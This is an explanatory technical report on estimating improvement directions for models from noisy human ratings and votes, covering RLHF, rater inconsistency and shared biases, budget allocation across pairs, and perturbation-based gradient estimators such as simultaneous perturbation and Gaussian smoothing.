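# Optimising against noisy human feedback: estimating improvement directions from averaged ratings

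## Noisy ratings and the direction of improvement

Optimising against noisy human feedback means adjusting a model so that people would judge its outputs to be better, using only human judgements that contain errors as evidence. The model is usually a language model, but the same mathematics applies to image generators and robot controllers. Developers ask people to rate outputs out of seven or to choose the better of two. The answers conflict, and developers have to use them to work out which way to move the model's parameters.

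*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure, known as RLHF, in three stages. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on responses that people wrote. Then they collect comparisons between pairs of model responses and use them to fit a reward model that predicts the score of a new response. Finally, they train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model, commonly with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the model. A smaller family of methods skips the reward model and estimates directly from the ratings which change to the parameters would improve the model.

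### The model and its objective

Write θ for the model's parameters, a list of d numbers, where d runs into the billions for a large language model. Given a prompt x, the model assigns probabilities to possible outputs and draws one of them, y, at random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer today and a poor one tomorrow. Let r(x, y) be the true quality of that output, meaning the mark raters would give it if they judged without error. The objective is the average:

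V(θ) = E[r(x, y)], with x drawn from the prompts that users send and y from the model with parameters θ.

The goal of training is to raise V. Raters may want different things, so defining V as an average over them is an implicit choice. Liu and colleagues treat it as unsettled whether an average is the right target, or whether the target should be the preferences of a subgroup or of each person separately.

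Nobody can calculate V exactly, because that would take every prompt, every possible output and an infallible rater. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) contrasts this with most work on training language models without gradients, where the algorithm can calculate the loss at any setting of the parameters. With human feedback, the algorithm has to estimate even the value of V from a sample of outputs and a sample of fallible ratings of them.

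### The gradient, and why no one can compute it through a rater

Suppose someone moves the parameters a small distance μ in a direction v, where v is a list of d numbers with total length one. If V is smooth, it changes by approximately

V(θ + μv) − V(θ) ≈ μ⟨g, v⟩.

The gradient g is a list of d slopes, each giving the rate at which V rises when one parameter increases and the others stay fixed. The brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. For example, if a model has two parameters and g = (3, 4), moving 0.1 along the first parameter alone raises V by about 0.3. Moving 0.1 in the direction of g, which is (0.6, 0.8) after scaling to length one, raises V by about 0.5. No other direction raises V more for a step of that length, which is why the gradient is called the direction of steepest improvement.

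A small enough step in any direction v whose inner product with the gradient g is positive also raises V. An estimate of g can therefore be badly off and still be useful, as long as it is within 90 degrees of g. Most methods for noisy feedback depend on this tolerance.

Ordinary training finds g by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule to every operation between the parameters and the loss, so each operation needs a known derivative. A rating depends on θ through the model's probabilities, a random draw of text and a person reading it, and no one has a formula for how that person's rating would change if the wording shifted slightly. PPO differentiates only the model's probabilities, so it needs only a number for each output from the rater or the reward model. Zeroth-order methods go further and treat everything from the parameters to the rating as a black box, using only evaluations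 or comparisons of V.

Methods that follow a gradient stop at a stationary point, where g is zero or nearly so. If V had a single smooth peak, that point would be the top. For a neural network it might be the top of a minor hill, or a saddle that rises in some directions and falls in others, and the convergence theorems in this field mostly guarantee only a stationary point. Usually θ is called "ε-stationary" when the length of the gradient is at most ε, but the definition varies even between papers by the same people. Zhang and Ying (2024) required the squared length to be at most ε, whereas *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) uses the length itself. An ε of 0.01 therefore allows a gradient of length 0.1 under the 2024 definition and 0.01 under the 2025 one, so the two papers' convergence rates are comparable only after conversion.

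### Scores and votes

Feedback comes in two forms. A score is a number for one output, and the usual model of it is

score = r(x, y) + error,

where the error averages zero. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, take the error to follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

A comparison, or vote, is a one-bit answer about which of two outputs, A or B, is better. (Some methods ask about two batches of outputs instead.) To connect votes with quality, theorists assume a link function, which turns the difference in quality into the probability of a vote for A. It has to equal one half when the outputs are equally good, and it has to rise with the difference. The most common choice is the logistic function:

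P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ[r(A) − r(B)])).

This is the Bradley-Terry model. Zhang and Ying describe the constant γ as the rater's expertise. When γ is zero, every vote is a coin toss, and when γ is large, the rater picks the better output almost every time. With γ equal to 1, a quality difference of 0.1 gives A 52.5% of the votes, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. For quality differences near zero, the curve is almost a straight line with slope γ/4, so a small difference moves A's share of the votes even less from 50%.

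The formula can be explained by the random utility model, which goes back to Thurstone's work in the 1920s. In this model, a rater perceives each output's shared quality plus a private random component, and picks the output with the larger sum. As Zhang and Ying recount, a normally distributed private component gives the probit link, and one that follows the Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) gives the logistic link. Both are little more than convenient guesses about human judgement. Zhang and Ying's *Sign-SZPO* calls the assumption of a known link "arguably restrictive", since preferences vary over time and between people, and requires only that better outputs win more often.

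Absolute quality cannot be recovered from votes, because adding ten points to the quality of every output would not change any vote. Votes can only show differences in quality. This loss doesn't matter for finding an improvement direction, which also depends only on differences.

A mark out of seven carries more than one bit, but Shah and colleagues showed that scores have less of an advantage over comparisons than this suggests. When the link is known and qualities lie in a bounded range, the error of the best estimate shrinks at the same rate for both forms of feedback as judgements accumulate, and only the constants differ. The choice then depends on how noisy a single judgement is. In experiments on a variety of tasks, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found that scores were often significantly noisier per judgement than comparisons. Calibration may be part of the reason,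 since a rater who marks everything generously distorts scores but can still say which of two outputs is better.

### How much feedback a small gain takes

"Heavy noise" has two different meanings in this literature. The more familiar one is a weak signal, where the errors are well behaved but large relative to the improvement one hopes to detect.

Suppose single ratings on a 7-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, including both variation between outputs and rater error, and a change to the model improves true quality by 0.1 points. We estimate the gain by collecting n ratings of outputs from each of the old and new models, all with independent errors, and subtracting the averages. The difference between one rating from each model has variance 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5, so the standard error of the averaged difference is √(4.5/n). For a gain of 0.1 to be two standard errors above zero, the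 standard error must be 0.05. This requires n = 4.5/0.05² = 1,800 ratings per model, or 3,600 in total.

Votes lead to a similar figure. Under the logistic link with γ = 1, a latent gain of 0.1 gives the new model a 52.5% win rate, 0.025 above an even split. The standard error of a win rate near one half is 0.5/√n, so 0.025 equals two standard errors when n = 1,600 votes. This is close to 1,800 partly by coincidence, because 0.1 on the latent scale and 0.1 points out of seven are different amounts of quality. If the raters in the first example voted by privately scoring both outputs, with normal errors, and naming the higher, they would need about 2,800 votes. The 1,600 also assumes that the latent difference is 0.1 in every pair. Real pairs differ by much more in both directions. Because the logistic curve flattens away from zero, that variation pulls the overall win rate closer to 50% and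 raises the number of votes needed.

Two standard errors is also a lenient standard. If the true gain is exactly two standard errors, the measured gain will fall below that threshold about half the time. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) uses a 90% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level, which requires roughly 2.63 divided by the squared margin, or about 4,200 votes for a 52.5% win rate. Under either standard, the number of votes needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the number of votes.

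Margins this small occur in practice. Lee examined 34 pairs of chatbots with at least 200 votes each on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers. Six pairs, or 17.6%, had margins of 0.10 or less, and the median margin among those six required about 500 votes. Six pairs is a small sample, although the share was 41% in a set of code-generation comparisons. These pairs are also separate products, whereas an optimiser compares a model with a slightly altered copy of itself, so its margins would probably be far smaller.

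All of these counts assume independent errors, and they are fragile on that point. Lee calculates that a margin of 0.05 takes 1,051 independent votes, but that a correlation of only 0.001 between all the votes puts the same reliability out of reach at any sample size. (In the Arena data, votes on the same prompt showed next to no such correlation.)

Training can use votes one at a time instead of collecting 1,600 before every step. Consider an optimiser that can move only left or right along a line, and that gets one rater's vote at each step and moves in the direction of that vote. If each vote has a 52.5% chance of being right and the slope stays the same, 1,600 steps take the optimiser an average of 80 steps uphill, with a standard deviation of 40. The average is two standard deviations above zero, just as it would be if all 1,600 votes went into one large test at the start, but here the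 model moves as the votes come in.

The idea is older than machine learning as a field. In *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, Robbins and Monro (1951) considered how to find the setting at which an unknown, steadily rising function reaches a given value, using only noisy experiments. Their method chooses each new setting based on the results so far, and the settings converge on the answer without the experimenter having to measure the function precisely at any of them. A year later, Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1952) did the same for finding a maximum in *Stochastic Estimation of the Maximum of a Regression Function*. Their scheme takes a noisy measurement on each side of the current point and steps towards the higher one. It handled a single adjustable number, and the proof required a function with one peak and strong concavity, as *An Adaptive Multidimensional Version of the Kiefer-Wolfowitz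 Stochastic Approximation Algorithm* recounts. Language models meet neither condition, so the modern theorems guarantee convergence only to stationary points.

### Heavy tails

In the other sense of heavy noise, extreme errors are frequent, whatever the typical error size. In *Stochastic Zeroth-Order Optimization Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, El Bakkali, Chayti and colleagues (2026) describe this with a tail exponent p between 1 and 2. They assume that the probability of an error larger than t is at most (σ/t)^p, where σ sets the scale of the errors. With p = 1.5, an error larger than 10σ can occur as often as about once in 32 draws, compared with less than once in a billion billion under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With a tail this thick, the variance can be infinite, in which case a standard error like those above has no meaning.

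Averaging reduces error more slowly when the noise in the ratings is heavy-tailed. With finite variance, four times as many ratings halve the error of an average. With tail exponent p between 1 and 2, the error after n ratings shrinks like n^(−(p−1)/p), so halving it takes eight times as many ratings for p = 1.5 and sixty-four times as many for p = 1.2. A predictable number of extra ratings can therefore make up for a weak signal, but heavy tails can make the number needed impractical. A single extreme rating can also distort a plain average. The usual remedy is to change how the ratings are averaged, for instance by clipping extreme values to a threshold.

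How much this second problem affects human ratings is much less clear. A mark between 1 and 7 cannot have a standard deviation above 3, and a vote cannot have one above 0.5, so neither is heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Extreme values can arise when the scale has no upper limit, or when an algorithm converts votes back into differences in quality. For example, inverting the logistic formula for a unanimous vote gives an infinite difference unless the algorithm caps it. The evidence that El Bakkali and colleagues cite for heavy tails comes from gradients in language-model pretraining, image classification and reinforcement learning, not from people's ratings. *Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Nonsmooth Optimization with Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) is closer to the case of noisy scores, because it places the heavy-tailed error on the measured values of the objective rather than on its gradients, but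 it assumes this error rather than measuring it in raters.

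## What averaging removes and what it leaves

Averaging cancels errors that vary from one rating to the next, but not an error that every rating contains. The value of collecting more ratings therefore depends on where the errors come from.

When raters compare outputs from an old model with outputs from a slightly altered copy, several things besides a difference in quality can affect the result. A rater may answer the same question differently on another day. Two raters may want different things from an answer. The sampled prompts and outputs may happen to favour one model. Raters' standards may drift over weeks as they tire or their instructions change. Raters may also share an error, such as overrating long, confident or flattering answers.

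Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, split wrong votes into mislabelling and uncertainty. Under mislabelling, each vote flips with a fixed probability ε, however obvious the better output is. Under uncertainty, the chance of a wrong vote depends on how close the two outputs are, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Mislabelling multiplies every win rate's margin over 50% by 1 − 2ε. If ε is 0.25, a win rate of 52.5% becomes 51.25%, and detecting the margin takes four times as many votes. Im and Li cite earlier work that puts the noise in HH-RLHF, a popular preference dataset, above 25%, although such a figure makes sense only if each pair has a right answer.

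### How often raters agree

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that preference datasets rarely include the same person's answer to the same question twice. One exception is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which people chose between two chatbot answers to their own past queries. Ten of them came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs (68%). They did so in 34 of the 46 pairs where they had first called one answer "much better", and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better".

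Suppose a rater has a usual preference on each pair and votes for it with probability p. Two votes then match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.68 when p = 0.8. Under this model, a 68% match rate means that about one vote in five goes against the rater's own usual preference. Ten people are a small sample, and a second answer of "about the same" would have counted as a change. An AI screener had also picked out pairs that differed substantially, whereas an optimiser compares a model with a near-copy of itself, so its raters may well be less consistent.

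Numerical ratings also vary when the same person repeats them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were, on a scale with a maximum of 5. When they saw a pair again after a long delay, with the order reversed, they gave exactly the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases. Similarity may be easier to judge than quality.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets with 100-point scales for cases where the same person had rated very similar items more than once. In PRISM, which holds ratings of chatbot responses, a person's ratings of near-identical items differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases (19.9%). One rater gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, ratings differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases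 (35.7%). Some of the PluriHarms differences may be justified, because the prompts were only similar. However, among 281 observations of prompt pairs that the researchers considered equivalent in meaning, 16.7% still differed by more than 30 points.

Agreement between people ranges from chance level to almost total, depending on the question. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in chatbots, three raters chose between responses in the same conversations. Pairs of raters agreed 57.6% of the time on average, and one pair agreed 49.1% of the time, no better than chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.02 to 0.23. By contrast, two annotators in *PairPref* (2026) agreed on 99.25% of 400 judgements about whether a user's stated preference applied to a situation.

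Scores from different raters can also correlate closely. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of raters among nine people marking AI responses. A correlation rises when the responses range from terrible to excellent, and it isn't affected by differences in severity, so it is weak evidence of how well the same people would separate two nearly equal outputs. Differences in severity can be large. Among the experts who supplied aesthetic ratings for *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), one gave an average mark of 2.30 and another 3.65. The share of marks at either end of the five-point scale ranged from 10% for one expert to 81% for another. A constant difference in severity cancels if the same person scores both outputs and the developer uses only the difference between the two scores.

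Comparing how often people agree with each other and with themselves can separate inconsistency from differing tastes. Two people with identical tastes, each voting with their usual preference 80% of the time, would agree with each other on 68% of pairs, as often as each agrees with themselves. If they agree less often than that, their tastes differ. The 57.6% in *AttuneBench* is lower, but it comes from a different task and different people, so the ten-point gap doesn't measure differences in taste.

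### How to spend a fixed number of ratings

Take N pairs of outputs, each with one output from the old model and one from the new, and let M raters judge each pair by scoring both outputs. Rater j's score difference on pair i is

D_ij = Δ_i + e_ij.

Here Δ_i is the average difference that the whole population of raters would report for pair i, and e_ij is rater j's departure from that average, whether through inconsistency or taste. Δ_i itself varies, because the better model sometimes draws the worse output. Write σ_b² for the variance of Δ_i between pairs and σ_r² for the variance of e_ij between raters. Averaging over the M raters of one pair divides the rater variance by M but leaves Δ_i alone, so the pair's average has variance σ_b² + σ_r²/M. Averaging over N independent pairs then divides everything by N:

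variance of the estimate = σ_b²/N + σ_r²/(NM).

Adding raters per pair shrinks only the second term, while adding pairs shrinks both. With a fixed budget of B = NM judgements, the variance is (Mσ_b² + σ_r²)/B, which is smallest when M = 1. For example, let σ_b² = 1, σ_r² = 2 and B = 1,000. One judgement on each of 1,000 pairs gives a variance of 0.003 and a standard error of 0.055. Ten judgements on each of 100 pairs give a variance of 0.012 and a standard error of 0.11. At ten judgements per pair, it would take 4,000 judgements to bring the variance down to 0.003.

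This assumes that new pairs cost almost nothing. In the example, adding a second judgement to each pair is worthwhile only if producing a pair costs more than having someone judge it. Generating text with a language model usually costs far less than paying someone to read it, so one judgement per pair is the sensible default. A second judgement could be worthwhile for a robot controller, where a new pair may require two physical trials.

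The closest experimental test comes from emotion labelling. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) compared spreading a fixed number of labels evenly across items with concentrating them on fewer items. Spreading them evenly gave better results in all 15 budget settings, and the improvement was statistically significant in 14. The aim was to predict how a panel would label the items, which is related to estimating an average but not the same.

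Some work on evaluation instead favours more ratings on fewer items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, at a fixed budget, as many as 100 responses per item could make a comparison between two models more reproducible. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) studied the same trade-off, and The Decoder reports that in its simulations the usual one to five raters per example were often too few. But those simulations use a metric to compare how closely each model matches the human judgements of each item. One rating gives a poor estimate of how opinion divides on an item, and these errors need not average out across items. The variance formula applies only to a plain average of differences. Methods that convert each pair's vote share into a difference in value need many raters per pair for a similar reason.

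The formula also assumes that every judgement comes from a different rater. If only R people make all the judgements, and each leans towards one model's style, the variance gains a third term, σ_a²/R, where σ_a² is the variance of those leanings. If five raters' leanings have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, this term alone gives a standard error of 0.3/√5 ≈ 0.13, which is larger than the 0.1-point gain in the earlier example. Collecting more pairs from the same raters does not reduce it.

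### Errors that raters share

The same limit appears whenever errors are correlated. Suppose n ratings each have variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains n variances, each equal to σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n.

Independent ratings would give σ²/n, so n correlated ratings are worth only

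n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.1, a hundred ratings are worth 9.2 and a thousand are worth 9.9. No number of them is worth more than 1/ρ = 10.

The budget rule is a special case of this. Judgements of the same pair share the random variation from drawing that pair. In the earlier example, this shared part was one unit of variance out of three, so ρ = 1/3. Ten judgements of one pair are therefore equivalent to 2.5 judgements of fresh pairs, hence the factor of four.

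The best measurements of shared error come from language models that developers use as substitute raters. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 items, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent voters of the same accuracy.

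*RoPoLL* (2026) found average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between the scores of 13 AI judges. At those correlations, averaging any number of judges is worth at most 1.4 to 2 independent judges. Ignoring the correlation can change the result of a significance test. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges cast 1,000 votes on 100 pairs. A test that treated the votes as independent gave a z-score of 2.03, just above the usual threshold of 1.96, while a test that counted each pair once gave 1.52.

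Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) write in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that nobody has directly measured the equivalent correlation among RLHF raters. They argue that it could be substantial, because raters often work for the same vendor, under the same rules and on the same material. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with an illustrative correlation of 0.1 within each group, their judgements are worth about 48 independent ones. The near-zero correlation in Lee's Chatbot Arena data may not carry over, since Arena voters are members of the public rather than a managed workforce.

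A taste that every rater shares is worse than correlation between raters because it moves the average itself, and correlations may not reveal it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe the effect using the fraction f of votes that come from raters in some altered state and the amount δ by which that state shifts the probability of preferring an output. The overall win rate moves by fδ, whatever the correlation. With f = 0.2 and δ = −0.15, it falls by three percentage points, so a model that should win 52.5% of votes would win 49.5%. Collecting more votes would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

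They propose specifically that raters under prolonged strain come to favour answers offering immediate emotional validation. They have no direct evidence for this hypothesis about drift, and they describe tests but have not run them. Existing knowledge about strain among such workers comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling. The evidence that raters favour flattery is firmer. They report that Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found people more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views.

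An error that raters share changes the improvement direction only if it varies between outputs. If raters add half a point to every output, the differences between scores stay the same. If they add more for longer answers, the averaged scores estimate V plus a bonus for length. The gradient of that sum is g + h, where g is the gradient of V and h is the gradient of the bonus. As long as h is shorter than g, the sum is within 90 degrees of g and is still an improvement direction. But g shrinks as the model approaches a stationary point of V, and h does not necessarily shrink with it, so a shared taste that does little harm early in training may still determine where training ends. Training heads for a point where g + h = 0. If h is not zero there, a small step along g would still raise V, though it would reduce the bonus.

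Inconsistent ratings can also be skewed in one direction. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The scale itself may explain part of the difference between the halves, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. It is also untested whether removing such raters leads to a better model. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that careless answers cancel out. Medians and clipping limit the effect of rare extreme ratings, but they don't correct an error that most raters make.

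### Is there one true score?

So far, this report has treated disagreement as error around a correct value. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, state the usual version of this premise, which is that each output has a hidden true value and human estimates of it are noisy because raters use subjective criteria, weight those criteria differently, and perceive small differences poorly. Only the last is plainly a mistake, since a rater who values brevity over thoroughness isn't misreading the output.

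Averaging works even when there is no single true score. Let r_k(x, y) be the score person k would give without error, and define r(x, y) as the average of r_k over all the people the model serves. V is then the expected satisfaction of a randomly chosen person. If the raters are a random sample of those people, differences in taste become sampling variation, and one judgement per pair still gives an unbiased estimate of the average difference.

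This target can be reasonably defended on moral grounds. A developer who ships one model to everyone has to settle conflicts somehow, and an average counts each person once while giving strong preferences more weight than weak ones. But the weighting works only if people use the scale in comparable ways. An expert who gives extreme marks 81% of the time can shift an average more than one who does so 10% of the time, even if they care equally. The raters also have to resemble the users, and a workforce from a few vendors may not.

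The standard objection to averaging is that the average may represent nobody. Suppose half the raters give a blunt answer 7 and a gentle one 3, and the other half do the reverse. Both answers average 5, a score no one gave, and a vote between them would split evenly. The developer would see the same result if every rater had tossed a coin. Reducing the ratings to a single label loses even more. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* gives an example of two texts that both have the majority label "toxic", although the majority is much clearer for one of them.

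Defenders of averaging can argue that a compromise may be the right result for a shared model. If everyone rated a third answer 5.5, it would have the highest average without being anyone's favourite, and it would spare half the users an answer they would rate 3. Another option is to average within groups, or to let the model use what it knows about the person asking. That gives a better target but a noisier estimate. With ten groups of equal size, each group receives a tenth of the ratings, so its standard error is about 3.2 times as large. Splitting makes sense when a check shows that the groups' improvement directions differ by more than the added noise.

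Majority votes can also form a loop of preferences, which averages of people's scores never can. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which raters prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. Three equal groups with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB would produce this result. No set of scores can reproduce it under the Bradley-Terry model, because each two-to-one vote implies a score difference of log 2, but the differences around the loop must add up to zero. The loop appears because a vote records which answer someone prefers but not by how much. For the same reason, a majority can favour an output with the lower mean value.

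Ghafouri and colleagues make a different objection, that some answers aren't preferences at all. They borrow the term "non-attitude" from survey research for a response by someone who has no opinion but answers anyway. Raters construct other responses on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. One rater gave a dangerous request about a nuclear reactor 100 for harm in one wording and 0 in another. The researchers argue that one noise model can't cover every case, because an answer that contains no information needs different treatment from one that depends on the framing. They partly accept the usual reply that a noise model can absorb all this, agreeing that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning from.

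Pure non-attitudes mainly increase the number of votes needed to estimate a direction. If a fraction q of votes are coin tosses, the margin is multiplied by 1 − q, so when half the votes are coin tosses, developers need four times as many votes for the same reliability. Answers that depend on presentation are a more serious problem because they can systematically favour one side. Randomising the order removes the effect of a habit of choosing whichever answer comes first, but it can't remove the effect of a liking for a polished style, because the style is part of the output. Developers also can't tell from the ratings whether that liking is an error or a legitimate taste.

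Collecting one judgement on each fresh pair, as the budget rule recommends, produces the most precise average, but it cannot show how much of the variation comes from differences between pairs, inconsistent raters or disagreement between raters. This is a reason to depart slightly from the rule. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of items. Showing some pairs twice to the same person and once each to several people would separate these sources, but would make the average slightly less precise.

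## Estimating a direction by perturbing the model

A precise average rating can show whether one change improved a model, but not which change to try. A model with d parameters can be changed in d independent directions, and raters see only its outputs. Perturbation methods make small changes to the parameters, collect numerical scores for the results, and combine the scores into an estimate of the gradient g.

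### One parameter at a time, or all of them at once

The most direct approach applies Kiefer and Wolfowitz's scheme to each parameter in turn. Raise parameter i by μ and score an output, then lower it by μ from its original value and score another. Write s(θ) for the noisy score of an output from the model with parameters θ, and e_i for a move of length one in parameter i alone. The estimated slope is

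ĝ_i = [s(θ + μe_i) − s(θ − μe_i)] / (2μ).

Estimating a direction by perturbing the model is a finite-difference method. Estimating the full gradient this way takes two ratings per parameter, so a model with a billion parameters would need two billion ratings before its first step.

James Spall's *Multivariate stochastic approximation using a simultaneous perturbation gradient approximation* (1992) cut the number to two, whatever the value of d. His method tosses a coin for each parameter and moves all of them at once, each up or down by the same amount c, and then makes the opposite move from the same starting point. If Δ is the list of +1s and −1s from the coin tosses, the estimate for parameter i is

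ĝ_i = [s(θ + cΔ) − s(θ − cΔ)] / (2cΔ_i).

The numerator is the same for every parameter, but the estimate still recovers d different slopes on average. For small c and noise-free scores, the numerator is 2c times the sum of g_jΔ_j over all parameters j. Dividing by 2cΔ_i leaves g_i plus a term g_jΔ_j/Δ_i for every other parameter j. Each extra term is as likely to be positive as negative, so these terms average to zero over the coin tosses.

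In the earlier example, where g = (3, 4), the estimate is (7, 7) if the two coins agree and (−1, 1) if they differ. Neither is close to g, but their average is exactly g. Both are within 90 degrees of g, which makes them improvement directions. Without noise, every estimate is an improvement direction unless the trial direction is at right angles to g, in which case the estimate is zero.

*An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization* (Spall, 1998) compares finite differences with simultaneous perturbation on a simulated wastewater treatment plant controlled by a neural network with 412 weights. After the first few steps, the two methods had similar accuracy at each step, but finite differences used 824 evaluations per step and simultaneous perturbation used 2. Over 80 steps, the totals were 65,920 and 160 evaluations.

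Part of this saving comes from how far each method moves the model. Shifting every parameter by c moves the model a distance of c√d, whereas a finite difference moves it only c. A longer move produces a larger difference in quality for the same rating noise. If V bends so sharply that both methods must keep to the same total distance μ, each parameter can shift by only μ/√d. Rating noise then contributes d times as much to the squared error as it does in a full sweep of finite differences, which cancels the d-fold saving in ratings. Spall accepts that the relative efficiency depends on the shape of the objective, but argues that his method is more efficient in most practical problems. Even when the saving is cancelled, his method lets the model move after two ratings instead of 2d.

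### Why the estimates average to a gradient

Since Δ_i is either +1 or −1, dividing by it is the same as multiplying by it. Let u = Δ/√d, which has length one, and μ = c√d, the total distance moved. Spall's estimate then becomes

ĝ = (d/2μ)[s(θ + μu) − s(θ − μu)]u.

This form also works for other random directions, including a u drawn uniformly from the unit sphere. The score difference measures the slope along u, and multiplying by u turns that slope into a vector. The squares of u's d entries add up to one, so each square averages 1/d, and the products of different entries average zero. The average of ⟨g, u⟩u is therefore g/d, and the factor d scales it back to g.

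That argument treats V as a straight slope. For a curved V, the average of ĝ is still exactly a gradient, but of a smoothed objective V_μ(θ), the average of V over a ball of radius μ around θ. Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan (2004), in *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting*, proved the identity

∇V_μ(θ) = (d/μ) E[V(θ + μu)u],

with u uniform on the sphere. With a single parameter, the ball is the interval from θ − μ to θ + μ. Sliding it slightly to the right adds a sliver where V is V(θ + μ) and removes one where V is V(θ − μ). The slope of the interval's average is therefore [V(θ + μ) − V(θ − μ)]/(2μ), which is also what the right-hand side gives when u is +1 or −1 with equal probability. With more parameters, sliding the ball adds a thin layer at the front and removes one at the back, so the change depends only on V at the surface, weighted by the outward direction u. The factor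 d/μ is the ratio of the ball's surface area to its volume.

Because u and −u are equally likely, V(θ + μu)u and −V(θ − μu)u have the same average. Taking half of each gives the two-point form:

∇V_μ(θ) = E[(d/2μ)(V(θ + μu) − V(θ − μu))u].

Rating errors that average zero don't change this. V doesn't need to be differentiable, because averaging over a ball smooths out its kinks. Kornilov, Shamir and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerated Zeroth-order Method for Non-Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization Problem with Infinite Variance*, use this smoothing to handle non-smooth objectives. If V changes by at most K per unit of distance, V_μ is within Kμ of V, but the gradient of V_μ can change at a rate of up to √d·K/μ. A smaller radius μ therefore keeps V_μ closer to V but lets its gradient change faster, which can make V_μ harder to optimise.

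Gaussian smoothing replaces the ball with a bell curve. Each entry of the direction z comes from a standard normal distribution, and the estimate is [s(θ + μz) − s(θ − μz)]z/(2μ). There is no factor d, because z is already about √d long. A given μ therefore moves the model about √d times further than in the spherical version, which matters when comparing papers. *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) credits Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017) with the result that this estimate averages to the gradient of the smoothed objective, V_μ. This objective is a weighted average of V, with weights from a bell curve centred on θ. Moving θ changes the weights but not V, so one can differentiate the known formula for the bell curve without needing a formula for V. Differentiating multiplies each weight by z/μ. *Parameter Critic* (2020) applies the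 method to control policies, scoring each trial direction with two noisy runs of the system, one on either side of the current policy.

Evolution strategies use the same calculation with a vocabulary from biology. The developer creates a population of n perturbed copies of the model, scores each one, and updates

θ ← θ + (η/nμ) Σ s_k z_k,

where copy k has perturbation z_k and score s_k, and η is the step size. Copies with higher scores pull the parameters harder towards themselves. The 2017 version by Salimans and colleagues also tests the mirror image of each perturbation, and Pan, Xia and Chan (2026), in *When Do Rankings Beat Signs?*, group it with Spall's method and Gaussian smoothing for this reason. Researchers have since tried evolution strategies on language models with billions of parameters.

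### How far to move

The perturbation size μ affects two errors in opposite ways. Suppose V is L-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. The gradient of V_μ is the average of V's gradients over a ball of radius μ around θ, so it differs from g by at most Lμ. *On Adaptivity in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) bounds the difference between V_μ and V by Lμ²/2 for the same ball.

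A larger μ reduces the error from rating noise. If the two scores have independent errors with variance σ², their difference has variance 2σ². The estimate multiplies that difference by d/(2μ), so noise contributes an expected squared error of (d/(2μ))² × 2σ² = d²σ²/(2μ²) for a single direction. Averaging n directions divides this by n.

A further error remains even when the ratings are perfect, because each estimate points along a random u. Adding up the variances that *Stochastic Variational Optimization* (2018) gives for each parameter under Spall's method produces (d − 1)‖g‖²/n for small perturbations, or about d‖g‖²/n. Altogether, the expected squared error is roughly at most

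L²μ² + d²σ²/(2μ²n) + d‖g‖²/n.

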